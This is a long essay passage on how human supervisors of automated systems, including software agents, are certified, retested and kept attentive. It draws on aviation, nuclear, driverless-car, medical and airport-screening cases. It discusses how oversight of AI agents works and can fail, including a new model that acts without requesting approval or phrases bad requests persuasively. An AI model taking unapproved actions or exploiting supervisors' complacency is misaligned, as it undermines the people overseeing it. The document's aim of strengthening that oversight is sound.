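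According to Pilot Institute's *Part 108 Explained*, a guide from a company that sells courses to drone pilots, a flight coordinator would also need five hours of supervised experience operating the same make and model, and then five hours every 12 months to stay current. These hours are useful evidence that a general pilot's certificate does not provide, but they measure only exposure. The proposal is meant for drones that need very little from a person, so the five hours may include no intervention at all. The coordinator would then qualify by watching normal flights but be needed for abnormal ones, which is Bainbridge's problem again.

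The government would still examine each flight coordinator to establish whether they are a security threat, while the employer would establish whether they can do the job. For the security check, the Transportation Security Administration could check watchlists, immigration status and, using fingerprints, criminal records.

A good argument for this shift is that when software plans the routes and avoids other aircraft, an accident is more likely to come from poor maintenance, a bad procedure or an overloaded shift than from clumsy flying, and only the company can fix those. Pilot Institute quotes the FAA's reasoning that automation has shrunk the pilot's role and will keep shrinking it. But a personal licence also protects its holder. Pilots can refuse an unsafe flight on the grounds that they could lose their licence, and they can take that licence to another employer. A coordinator whose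 only qualification is the employer's word has neither protection, and Robodebt showed the danger of staff depending entirely on managers who reward volume. How serious this is depends on how closely the FAA inspects the companies, and CSIS doubts that the agency has enough inspectors for routine flights on this scale.

### Reactors and trading software

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has proposed a more careful version of the same idea. It licenses control-room operators at existing power plants individually. Under the October 2024 proposal for Part 53, a separate set of rules for new reactor designs, operators would need individual licences only if people must act to keep the plant safe in an accident. Otherwise, they would fall under a general licence, and the company would train and test them under a programme approved by the NRC, which would not examine each operator itself.

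To get the lighter treatment, the company must show in its safety analysis that the plant can do without human action. This is better than assuming that automation has made the supervisor less important. Regulators of other systems could also ask a deployer what the worst outcome would be if the supervisor did nothing or did the wrong thing. A reactor's designers can use physics to answer that question, but nobody can yet give a comparable answer for a software agent with access to a live database.

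For software, the closest existing rule is in finance. Since January 2017, FINRA, which oversees American brokerage firms, has required some people who work on trading algorithms to register as securities traders and pass the Series 57 exam. The rule covers whoever is mainly responsible for designing, developing or significantly changing an algorithmic strategy for trading shares and similar securities, and whoever supervises or directs that work day to day. It generally does not cover a junior programmer working under a registered lead developer.

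FINRA reasoned that people who write trading software should know the rules the software could break. This applies fairly well to software agents too, since a programmer can build a tool that issues refunds or deletes personal data without knowing the law on either. But the Series 57 exam tests knowledge of trading and market rules, not whether someone would notice at four in the morning that an algorithm has begun to behave strangely. The duty is also mostly about making and changing the strategy, so its wording is a poorer fit for someone who only watches it run.

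None of these rules would apply to the six supervisors on each shift at the hypothetical firm with 60 agents. Where the EU's AI Act requires a deployer to choose competent people, it names no credential or test. Some country or industry regulator may well have set an entry qualification for supervisors of software agents in general, but no such rule is well known. Many countries do restrict who may perform particular acts. If only a doctor may sign a prescription, a doctor has to sign one that an agent has drafted. These laws cover only a few kinds of action, and the firm may choose anyone to approve the rest, including every change to its databases.

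| Rule and role | Credential | Training | Test | Renewal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, technical supervisor | Engineering or technician qualification, driving licence, clean record | Manufacturer's course | No separate test stated | None stated |
| Germany, assistant | Three years' experience; licence for some tasks | Manufacturer's course | Practical, with simulated malfunctions | At least yearly |
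| California, remote assistant | Driving licence | General course, then one for each type of request | Company's own assessments | None stated |
| Part 108, flight coordinator (proposed 2025) | No pilot's certificate; security check | Five supervised hours on the model | Left to the company | Five hours every 12 months |
| Part 53, general licence (proposed 2024) | No individual application | Company programme approved by the NRC | Company exam | Under the same programme |
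| FINRA, algorithm developers and their supervisors | Registration as securities trader | None required | Series 57 exam | Yearly continuing education |

### Does a remote assistant need an American licence?

About half of Waymo's remote assistants work in the Philippines, and Waymo requires them to hold a local driving licence, not an American one. In its March 2026 report, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey calls this an unprecedented risk and finds no similar policy at the six other companies it wrote to. Its argument has four premises:

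1. Remote assistants meaningfully influence what driverless cars do on public roads.
2. People with this influence must know American road rules.
3. An American driving licence shows that they do.
4. A foreign licence does not, because road rules vary from place to place.

The report concludes that remote assistants should generally hold a US licence.

Waymo disputed the premise about influence in a letter to Markey on 17 February 2026, signed by its head of operations, Ryan McNamara. According to Waymo, the automated system does the driving, and an assistant only makes suggestions, which the system can reject. This argument deserves more credit than the report gives it. An assistant who answers a question about cones does not control the car, so the part of a driving test that examines car control has little to do with the work. Influence is also a very broad test, because it covers passengers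 who give directions and road workers who wave cars through, and nobody requires them to hold a licence for doing so.

A car can reject a suggested path if its sensors show something in the way, but it is much less able to reject a wrong answer to a question that its own software could not settle. All seven companies assured Markey's office that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, yet the Waymo car in Austin acted on a wrong answer, so an assistant's answer can decide what the car does. California's testing rules go beyond advice and require that assistants be able to immobilise the car or bring it to a controlled stop.

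Waymo's licence requirement is also hard to reconcile with a strong version of its defence. Requiring a licence implies that knowledge of the road matters, and the relevant roads are in Phoenix and Austin, not in Manila. Waymo's best reply is probably that a local licence shows general road sense and that its training can supply the American rules. That position is coherent, but whether it is right depends on how good the training is.

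An assistant needs to know American road rules for some requests but not others. Telling a car which of two lanes the cones have closed takes good eyesight and some sense of how roadworks look, but deciding whether it may cross a solid line to get around a parked lorry takes knowledge of the law. Certifying assistants by type of request could separate these cases.

The third premise is the weakest. Each American state issues driving licences based on its own rules, so a Michigan licence does not fully prove that its holder knows Texas law, although Texas's rules surely differ less from Michigan's than from those of the Philippines. An assistant may also have passed the test at 16 and never reread the handbook. In the report, the Austin case raises the question of whether the assistant held a US licence. But the complaint concerns the overseas half of the workforce, and this assistant worked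 in Michigan and so very probably held one. If so, the proposed requirement would not have prevented the best-known error by a remote assistant.

According to the report's notes, Motional, another driverless-car company, employs a few remote assistants who have no US licence because a physical disability prevents them from getting one. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey considers this very different from Waymo's policy and does not object to it. That is reasonable, but the office is conceding that a person can have the knowledge without the licence, and the argument was about the knowledge.

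A Philippine licence is poor evidence of knowing American law, but Markey's conclusion follows only if no other evidence would do. A written exam on the rules of each city that Waymo serves, with video of real scenes, would test the relevant knowledge more directly than a licence from any country. But a company exam lacks the independent examiner that a licence has. A company that urgently needs staff for the night shift gains by passing a weak candidate, whereas a state's licensing office does not. This seems to be the best reason for Markey's position, though his report hardly uses it. An outside body could meet the concern by setting the exam, without requiring a driving test.

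Another criticism in the report is that signals take longer to reach Waymo's overseas staff, at 250 milliseconds one way compared with 150 for those in the United States. This delay depends on where assistants work, and an American licence would not reduce it.

California's wording leaves open whether a foreign licence is enough. Section 227.40 requires "a valid driver's license" without naming an issuing country, and companies must record the jurisdiction that issued each one. A Philippine licence would seem to satisfy the text, unless the department reads "valid" as valid for driving in California. Germany makes a useful distinction based on what the assistant does. Those who clear a car to carry out a manoeuvre need a licence of the right class, even though the car does the driving, but those who give other kinds of help do not.

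Waymo could settle much of this by showing the same few hundred recorded requests to assistants in both countries, including scenes that depend on American rules, and comparing their hit rates and false-alarm rates. The report cites no such comparison from either side. If the two groups did equally well, the licence would be adding little. If the overseas group did worse only on questions about the law, better training might be enough.

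### A general credential or a certificate for each task

A degree or a driving licence comes from someone other than the employer. It is hard to falsify, lasts from job to job, and is quick for an inspector to check. It may also show a broad understanding that helps in situations no course has covered, which is probably the best argument for Germany's reliance on engineers. But the holder usually earned it for a different task, and it isn't updated when the system changes. Requiring it also excludes capable people, such as an assistant with ten years' experience and no diploma.

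Certification by task tests people on the work they will do, and a company can renew it whenever the software changes. One weakness, besides the employer's interest in the result, is that requests have to be sorted before anyone answers them. Suppose the firm with 60 agents certifies some supervisors for routine cleanup and others for deleting customer data. An agent that labels a deletion as cleanup will send it to a person with the wrong certificate, who has no particular reason to be suspicious. The requests that most need an expert are those the system has misinterpreted, and these are likely to be mislabeled.

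The other weakness is coverage. Suppose the firm's requests fall into eight types and each of the six supervisors on a shift holds certificates for four, spread at random. The chance that all six lack the certificate for a given type is 1 in 64, so on roughly one shift in eight there will be at least one type that nobody present may approve. If one supervisor is ill, this rises to almost one shift in four. A manager can do far better than chance by planning the rota around certificates, but must do so for every shift, including Sunday nights, and will still have no certificate holders for a new kind of request.

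Certification by task is the better starting point for supervisors of software agents, if only because no general credential yet tests anything close to the job. The firm could require one broad exam, set by someone outside the team that needs the staff, and then a certificate for each type of request with serious consequences. It would also need a rule for requests that fit no type or have no certified supervisor on duty. It is usually safest for the agent to wait, provided the firm has checked beforehand what harm a delay could do. Stopping a database migration halfway, for example, may do more damage than letting it finish.

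## Keeping and proving skill over time

A certificate records what a supervisor could do on the day of the test. It can go out of date because the supervisor's skill fades, the deployer updates the system, or the mix of requests shifts towards harder ones. Each can lower the supervisor's hit rate, and each needs a different remedy.

Suppose a supervisor catches 95 percent of harmful deletions but only 60 percent of harmful changes to access rights, which are harder to judge. If nine in ten harmful requests are deletions and the rest are changes to access rights, the overall hit rate is 91.5 percent. If the agents then take on new work and half of the harmful requests concern access rights, the hit rate falls to 77.5 percent, even though the supervisor still catches the same share of each type.

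A deployer can find the cause of a drop in supervisors' performance by keeping a large bank of past requests, sorted by type, and regularly testing supervisors on some they have not seen. If they do worse than they used to on old requests, their skill has faded and they need practice. If they still do well on old requests but badly on ones from the updated system, they need training on what changed. If the score for each type is steady and only the average has dropped, the mix of requests has shifted toward a harder type, and the deployer needs more training on that type or more people certified to handle it.

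### What pilots keep and what they lose

Skills fade at different speeds. In a 1971 experiment, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments, then tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls, but they had become much worse at recalling procedures, tracking their position and recognising abnormal situations. American rules similarly let a pilot without passengers fly in clear weather after almost two years away, but withdraw the right to fly on instruments after six months.

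Airline pilots fly regularly but leave much of the work to automation. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a NASA simulator. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 hours of experience. In one condition, they flew without the autopilot or the flight director, a display that tells them how to steer. Only two of the 16 ever practised this way, but the group's handling was mostly intact. During the arrival, the pilots strayed from an assigned course once in 48 chances and from an assigned altitude five times in 48.

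The pilots did worse without the flight management computer, which follows a programmed route and shows the aircraft's position on a map. None had practised navigating without it. A pilot who cannot land must break off the approach at a certain point, and seven of the 16 misplaced that point by two nautical miles or more. Six then flew the wrong heading, and only one pilot completed the exercise without an error.

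The researchers also secretly switched off the system that reports instrument faults, then made some instruments fail. When the altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, but 12 still followed it more than 300 feet off their assigned altitude. When a blockage made every airspeed reading wrong, 15 pilots flew on until the stall warning went off, and half of the 16 set it off four times or more. The pilots were much better at noticing a problem than at diagnosing it. A supervisor of software agents could sense that a request is odd but approve it anyway because they can't work out why.

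Casner and colleagues did not test the same pilots early in their careers or compare them with pilots who had flown without automation, so their results do not show how much skill the pilots had lost, or that automation was the cause. Navigating by hand may always have been the harder task. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors (correlation 0.56), which fits the idea that people keep cognitive skills by closely following what the automation does. But people who concentrate poorly might make more errors whether or not they have flown with automation.

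Refresher training did not obviously help. Seven of the pilots said they at least sometimes practised puzzling instrument readings in their airline's refresher training, but they handled the failures no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suggest that airlines may rehearse only a few familiar failures. A firm that shows its supervisors the same dozen bad requests every year will probably teach them to recognise only those requests.

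### Colonoscopy with and without AI

The best-known evidence on AI and fading skill comes from four endoscopy centres in Poland. In late 2021, they installed AI that marks possible polyps during a colonoscopy, then switched it on or off depending on the date. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in examinations done without AI in the three months before the installation and the three months after.

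This share fell from 28.4 percent (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4 percent (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so if the AI caused the drop, very experienced doctors got worse within months.

The study cannot show that using AI caused the fall in detection, because other things changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of diagnostic examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, and the later patients may have differed in ways that the researchers could not adjust for. The detection rate also fell most at the two centres that had started highest, which tends to happen by chance alone. The researchers had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting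 the bowel, and no comparison centre that went without AI throughout.

In the later period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, which is also below the 28.4 percent found before AI was introduced. The doctors may have lost so much skill that the AI could not make up for it, or something else may have lowered detection both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues favour the first explanation, and suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whose skills it had already weakened.

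Two other studies found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
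|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the less experienced doctors improved by a statistically significant amount while using the AI. The result does not rule out some loss of skill, because the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23 percent.

The Norwegian trial also tested doctors in a somewhat different situation, after the AI had gone for good, whereas the Polish doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be temporary. If so, the Polish doctors may have relaxed their attention without forgetting how to find polyps, which would need a different remedy from lost skill. The two studies, both co-authored by Yuichi Mori, would then not contradict each other.

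*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) studied a Japanese centre that had AI in half of its examination rooms, which resembles the Polish arrangement more closely. Among 4,712 matched patients over three years, detection without AI did not decline. However, the study covered only one centre, and doctors may improve over three years anyway, which could hide any loss of skill from using AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, treats the Polish result as an early signal. That seems right, because AI may well erode unassisted skill, but nobody knows by how much or for how long.

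For work closer to that of software agents, Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a randomised trial at Anthropic in which 52 engineers did a basic coding task. On a quiz about the task afterwards, those prompted to use an AI assistant scored 50 percent, compared with 67 percent for the others. They did particularly badly at diagnosing errors. The trial shows that people learn less when AI helps them, which is a different problem from forgetting. A 2018 study of accountants is more direct evidence of forgetting. After more than a decade of using an automated (non-AI) accounting system, they lost access to it and no longer knew how to do several routine tasks.

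Bainbridge predicted this kind of loss in 1983. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* repeats her argument for AI and proposes that employers require regular practice without the system. This makes sense for work that supervisors must take over if the agents stop. It is less certain that writing database changes by hand also makes someone better at judging an agent's changes, and Mori told Scientific American that there is no established remedy for deskilling.

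### Requalification in a nuclear control room

The control-room operators of American nuclear plants have one of the most demanding systems for keeping skill. To get a licence, they must pass a written examination and an operating test, which the NRC grades by its own published standard. Part 55 of the federal regulations then requires them to keep proving themselves. According to eCFR's *Title 10*, the government's online edition of these rules, as it stood in August 2026, an operator must:

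- complete a requalification programme of at most 24 months, which another follows immediately;
- pass a comprehensive written examination in each programme, and an operating test every year;
- work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter;
- have a medical examination every two years.

An operator who works too few shifts must complete 40 hours under supervision, including a full tour of the plant, before returning. The licence covers only one plant and expires after six years or when the operator leaves the company.

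The rules cover all three ways a certificate goes out of date. To counter fading skill, they list 27 manoeuvres and failures for operators to practise, using a simulator for any that the plant cannot provide. Operators practise for a loss of reactor coolant every year, although hardly any will ever face one, and for the failure of an automatic control system every two years. They must also know about every change to the plant's design and procedures. The company must choose lecture topics based on examination results and recent events in the plant, so that training can keep up with changes in the mix of problems. The NRC may approve a different programme if the company bases it on a systematic analysis of the job.

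The company writes and gives these tests, which raises the same worry about independence as California's certificates for remote assistants. But the NRC must approve the programme, can demand copies of the tests and may examine operators itself. Its inspectors also aim to observe control rooms and requalification training every quarter. No comparable outside body checks the tests used by a deployer of software agents.

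Part 55 may soon change. *The Future of Operator Licensing* (NRC, 2026) lists it among the rules under revision, and *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reports that in September the commission proposed a broad overhaul of reactor licensing and oversight. Part 53, which covers new reactor designs, has moved from proposal to regulation. The copy on the CustomsMobile website keeps the two-year limit, requiring each licensed operator to take a complete requalification examination at least every 24 months.

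These intervals are based on long experience and caution, but they do not prove that a yearly test is often enough. They also suit machines that change slowly.

### Pilots and a changed aircraft

Airlines check their pilots more often. Under the standard American rules, a captain must pass a proficiency check at least once a year and have either another check or a simulator training session about six months later. The proficiency check usually takes place in a simulator, which shows how the captain handles emergencies such as an engine fire. Once a year, a check pilot also watches the captain on an ordinary flight to see what the captain does when nothing is wrong. Many large airlines instead follow their own FAA-approved programmes, which may use different intervals.

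Besides passing these checks, a pilot needs a separate qualification, called a type rating, for each type of large aircraft or jet. When a manufacturer brings out a new version of an existing type, pilots can usually keep their rating but must learn the differences. The FAA divides this training into five levels, from reading a bulletin to flying a full simulator or the aircraft itself.

For the Boeing 737 MAX, the manufacturer and the regulator set the training level too low. Pilots of the previous 737 could move to the MAX after a short computer-based course. Boeing had a strong commercial reason to keep the documented differences between the two aircraft small, since airlines prefer an aircraft that needs little retraining. The course and the pilots' manual left out MCAS, new software that could repeatedly push the nose down because of a single faulty sensor. MCAS contributed to two crashes,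 in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people. When the FAA let the aircraft fly again in November 2020, it required simulator training.

### When the AI model changes several times a year

A firm that uses software agents may replace the underlying AI model every three months. If the firm followed the nuclear timetable, a supervisor would work with four models between operating tests and eight between written examinations. The firm therefore has to retrain supervisors when the model changes as well as at regular intervals.

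The firm will have more trouble than an airline in saying what changed. Boeing's engineers knew that they had added MCAS, but a model's developer can't list every change in a new model's behavior. The firm can find some of the changes by giving the old and new models the same few hundred recorded tasks and comparing their requests for approval. The new model may explain its requests more fluently, which makes bad ones look better, or combine three small changes in one request. It may also take actions without requesting approval where the old model would have requested it. Supervisors would never see these actions, so the firm has to look for them in the agents' logs.

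Someone then has to decide how much training the change requires. If the agents' requests look the same as before, a short notice may be enough. If the requests look different, supervisors should practise on examples from the new model. If the agents can now take new kinds of action, supervisors should pass a test before approving any of them. After the 737 MAX, it would be unwise to leave this decision to the team that wants to deploy the new model quickly.

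The firm can also switch five of its 60 agents first and send their requests only to supervisors who have trained on the new model. This makes the rota less flexible, but it gives the trainers real requests to teach with before the firm switches the rest. It works only if the firm can keep the old model running for the other 55 agents, so it should check how long its supplier will allow that.

### Test cases among real bags

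An annual test shows what people can do when they know they are being watched. Airports use a method called threat image projection to test baggage screeners without warning. Software occasionally inserts a picture of a gun, a knife or a bomb into an X-ray image of a passenger's bag. A screener who reports the threat gets a message that it was artificial, then checks the real bag without it. A screener who lets the bag through gets a message that they missed something. The system records both outcomes.

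These seeded tests measure performance at any hour and give immediate feedback on cases that are otherwise extremely rare. The European Union lets airports count them as a screener's recurrent image-recognition training if the library holds at least 6,000 images and the screener spends at least a third of their working hours on equipment that runs the tests.

The results are less useful for judging one person. Franziska Hofer and Adrian Schwaninger, who studied projection data from airport screeners in 2005, recommended pooling many results before assessing an individual. They also recommended using a large image library that represents the real threats and accounting for each image's difficulty, since a knife seen edge-on in a crowded bag is much harder to spot than a pistol seen from the side.

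People also miss more targets when targets are rare. In a laboratory experiment that year, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to find tools in cluttered images. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did. Later work, including a study of newly trained airport screeners, found the same tendency. Much of it arises because people who rarely find anything become more willing to say that nothing is there.

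Seeded tests partly counteract this by making threats less rare. If the firm with 60 agents adds two harmful requests to each supervisor's shift of 80, supervisors will see about 125 artificial faults for every real one. They will probably stay more suspicious, and so catch a larger share of harmful requests but also stop more harmless ones. Their score measures how they perform with the tests in place, and it may not hold if the tests stop. It is also a poor guide to how well they catch real faults that look nothing like the artificial ones.

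Staff can game such tests by learning to recognise repeated pictures or the slightly unnatural look of inserted ones. If managers count only the misses, a screener can also score well by reporting almost everything. Managers can game the tests too. In 2006, the inspector general of the US Department of Homeland Security found that officials at San Francisco's airport had followed undercover testers on security cameras and warned the screeners. Those tests used people carrying hidden objects, but managers would have the same motive with artificial images.

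Whether seeded tests do more good than harm may depend on trust between staff and management. Suppose all 26 of the firm's supervisors have a true hit rate of 90 percent, and each gets ten test cases a week. In an average week, about two will catch seven or fewer by chance alone. If managers reprimand those two, the others will soon see the tests as a trap and help each other spot them. Managers would do better to tell everyone in advance that the tests exist, use single misses only for teaching, and act against a person only after a long run of poor results.

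A fake request is also harder to make than a fake gun. Before deciding on an agent's request to delete a database, a careful supervisor will look up the database, read its logs and check when someone last used it. If the database does not exist, only careful supervisors will discover the test. The firm therefore has to create consistent false records for each test request, in a copy of the system where a wrong approval does no damage.

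### How many catches prove a high hit rate

A supervisor needs to catch 29 harmful requests in a row, with no misses, for the firm to show with 95 percent confidence that their hit rate is above 90 percent. If the true rate were exactly 90 percent, the chance of catching n requests in a row would be 0.9 to the power of n, which is 5.2 percent for 28 requests and 4.7 percent for 29.

These cases come up slowly in real work. If 1 percent of requests are harmful and a supervisor judges ten requests an hour, seeing 29 harmful ones takes about 290 hours, or 36 shifts. If the firm counts only serious faults that occur once in 5,000 requests, seeing 29 takes about seven years, even with no holidays. The firm also learns about a missed fault only if it later causes visible damage, so a clean record may mean that the supervisor caught everything or that nobody has noticed the misses yet.

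With two seeded cases per shift, 29 cases take only 15 shifts. But demanding a perfect score is hard on good supervisors. Someone with a true hit rate of 95 percent has only a 23 percent chance of catching 29 in a row. The firm can allow some misses and keep the same standard of proof, if it uses more cases:

| Cases in the test | Misses allowed | Chance that a supervisor with a 95% hit rate passes | Shifts at two cases per shift |
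|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 23% | 15 |
| 46 | 1 | 32% | 23 |
| 61 | 2 | 41% | 31 |
| 200 | 12 | about 80% | 100 |

A test that a good supervisor will usually pass therefore takes 100 shifts, or about five months. If a firm changes its model every three months, the requests will change before the test ends.

The team as a whole is much easier to measure. Its 18 shifts a day would produce about 250 seeded results a week, enough to estimate the average hit rate to within about four percentage points. Within a week or two of a model change, the firm could tell whether its supervisors had become noticeably worse, but not which ones had.

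Detecting a serious decline in a supervisor's skill takes less testing than proving that the supervisor meets a high standard. A test with 29 harmful requests that allows four misses would pass about 99 percent of supervisors with a true hit rate of 95 percent, but only about 4 percent of those whose rate has fallen to 70 percent. Germany's yearly practical test for assistants, which includes simulated malfunctions, is a precedent for testing people in a separate session. If the firm mixes the 29 requests with 87 harmless ones and allows four minutes for each, the test takes nearly eight hours. Giving it to all 26 supervisors after each of four model changes would take 104 shifts a year, less than half of one person's working time. The supervisors would know they were being tested and would probably try harder than they do on an ordinary shift, so the firm would still need the hidden cases.

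## Attention and fatigue during a shift

A supervisor who does well in a test session can still miss an obvious fault on an ordinary shift. One cause is the vigilance decrement, in which people detect fewer rare signals the longer they keep watch. It can affect a well-rested person within half an hour, and a break largely reverses it. A second cause is over-reliance on automation. People who have seen a system get things right hundreds of times check it less than they should, and they may do so from the first minute of a shift. A third cause is fatigue, which comes from too little sleep, too many hours awake, or work during the body's natural sleep period. Sleep is the only remedy for fatigue, although coffee can hide it for a while.

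A deployer that runs seeded tests can begin to tell these causes apart. If a supervisor misses more faults the longer they go without a break, and fewer again after the next one, the likely cause is the vigilance decrement. Misses that increase through the night regardless of breaks suggest fatigue. If supervisors mostly miss faults from the agents with the best records, they are probably relying on those records. The causes overlap, since a tired person has an extra reason to trust the system.

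### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers searched for German submarines over the Bay of Biscay. They were thoroughly trained and had good reason to try hard, but they missed more signals the longer they were on watch. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a book chapter about tank crews.

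Mackworth built a blank clock face with a pointer that moved one step every second. Twelve times in each half hour it jumped two steps, and the observer had to report each jump. In his 1948 results, accuracy fell by about 10 percent after 30 minutes and then declined more slowly for the rest of a two-hour watch. Later experiments with other tasks found that at least half of the loss usually comes in the first 15 minutes.

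Mackworth could reduce or eliminate the decline by interrupting the watch with a telephone call, giving a half-hour break, or telling people how they were doing. Urging them to be especially attentive had no effect, according to *The vigilance decrement*, Klein and Feltmate's (2025) review of 75 years of this research. The review also describes an experiment in which jumping spiders showed a similar decline within about 12 minutes, and a later one in which caffeine reduced the decline. A lack of professional discipline is therefore a poor general explanation for the decline.

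Researchers still disagree about what declines. In the signal detection terms used earlier, a watcher may become worse at telling signals from non-signals (a lower d′) or may demand stronger evidence before reporting one (a higher threshold). Two papers from 1963 reached opposite conclusions. In 2016, Thomson and colleagues argued that many reported falls in d′ are artefacts. Most watchers make almost no false alarms, so when their threshold rises, the false-alarm rate can hardly fall and only the hit rate drops, which looks like a fall in d′. Klein and Feltmate accept that this happens but think it goes too far to dismiss every reported fall in d′.

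People may also stop looking for short periods. Suppose a supervisor of software agents normally has a hit rate of 90 percent and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, which gives a d′ of 2.9. If this person starts approving one request in five without reading it, but judges the rest as well as ever, the rates become 72 percent and 4 percent. The calculated d′ drops to 2.3, and the threshold appears to have risen. Neither retraining nor an order to be stricter would help in this case.

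These experiments apply better to supervisors who watch running agents and rarely have to act than to those who answer requests. Mackworth's pointer moved 1,800 times in half an hour, while a supervisor in the firm with 60 agents receives five requests in that time and must answer each one. When events come this slowly, the research suggests that a rising threshold explains most of the misses, so supervisors may grow more reluctant to stop a request as the shift goes on. The classic decline is a greater danger for supervisors who mostly watch, but in some experiments where people watched 6 to 36 sources, their performance declined little or not at all over several hours, though they missed many signals throughout.

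### Trusting a system that is usually right

In 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh asked volunteers to fly a simple simulator by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. The volunteers had to step in whenever the system missed a fault. They caught about a third of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, and around 80 percent when its reliability kept switching between high and low. Volunteers whose only task was to monitor the gauges caught nearly all of the failures.

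Unlike the vigilance decrement, this pattern came from competing work and the system's steady record more than from time on watch. The volunteers gave their limited attention to the tasks that seemed to need it. This is often sensible, but it becomes over-reliance when people check the system less than its actual failure rate warrants.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the experiments on two problems. Complacency is failing to monitor a system properly, and it appears when a person has several tasks at once. Automation bias is following a system's wrong advice, or overlooking a problem because the system raised no alert. Both affect experts as well as beginners. Simple practice does not overcome complacency, and training, instructions and working in a team do not prevent automation bias.

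This does not necessarily conflict with the European Data Protection Supervisor's advice to show supervisors real failures in training. A person who has watched a system fail has had more than an instruction to be careful, and training can reduce over-reliance without removing it. A firm should still give that training, but it should not assume that supervisors who have had it will check everything.

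The problem also gets worse as the system improves, because people detect failures less well when failures are rare. A deployer that replaces a mediocre agent with an excellent one may find that its supervisors catch a smaller share of the remaining faults. Total harm could still fall. For example, if supervisors caught 90 of the old agent's 100 faults, and catch 6 of the 10 that the new agent produces in the same amount of work, the number they miss falls from 10 to 4. But the supervisors have contributed less to that result, and the deployer should not count on the old detection rate when it decides how much authority to give the new agent.

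### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car was on its second lap of a set route through Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if necessary. A woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, according to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), but the software never recognised her as a pedestrian or predicted her path.

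The software determined that a crash was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed the system not to use emergency braking if it could make a crash less severe but not prevent it, and relied on the driver to act instead. The driver was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked up about one second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour and killed her.

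Uber had good evidence that the driver was competent. Its three-week course included a written test, a driving test, and practice on a closed track with motorised pedestrian dummies. She had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber had given her an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond, which was probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

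Investigators ruled out fatigue. The operator had not worked from 14 to 16 March, and she had been driving for only about 45 minutes. She had returned home from a shift at 3:15 that morning and then had the chance to sleep for seven hours. The vigilance decrement also explains little, because her attention did not gradually fail while she tried to watch the road. The stream began before the car reached a public road, and she spent nearly a third of the trip looking down, including 26.5 continuous seconds on an earlier pass along the same stretch.

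The NTSB called the driver's prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". That is a reasonable interpretation, but the board also recognised that she had distracted herself deliberately. Uber could dismiss drivers for using a phone at the wheel. She could have avoided this choice, but people make it more readily after the car has handled dozens of laps without trouble.

Uber had also made the lapse more likely to end badly by cutting the crew from two people to one about five months before the crash. The second person had sat in the passenger seat and logged unusual events on a laptop while the driver watched the road. Uber then installed a tablet that made logging easier and gave both jobs to the driver, which let it run more cars. The board believed the second person had helped watch the road and, by being there, reminded the driver to do her job. Having to log events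 also gave the driver a reason to look away from the road now and then.

A camera in the car recorded the driver's face, so Uber could have found out. Its managers rarely reviewed the recordings, usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they identified 18 drivers who had broken the phone rule, then retrained nine and dismissed nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had looked at this driver's recordings.

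The board named the driver's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with the pedestrian's crossing and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. Prosecutors charged only the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. They had decided in 2019 not to charge Uber.

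When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car. A new camera system sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a manager. This was a better remedy than more training about phones, because the driver already knew the rule against using them.

### Approving what an agent asks

People who use software agents approve nearly all of the agents' requests. *Starting from a 97% Approval Rate* (2026) reports, from Anthropic's data, that users of Claude Code approve 97 percent of its requests to run a single command. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* gives 93 percent, though the two figures may cover different requests or periods.

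A 97 percent approval rate cannot show whether a supervisor is paying attention, because a perfect supervisor would also approve 97 percent of commands if three in a hundred were bad. The same limit applies to the finding that Spanish police officers nearly always followed VioGén.

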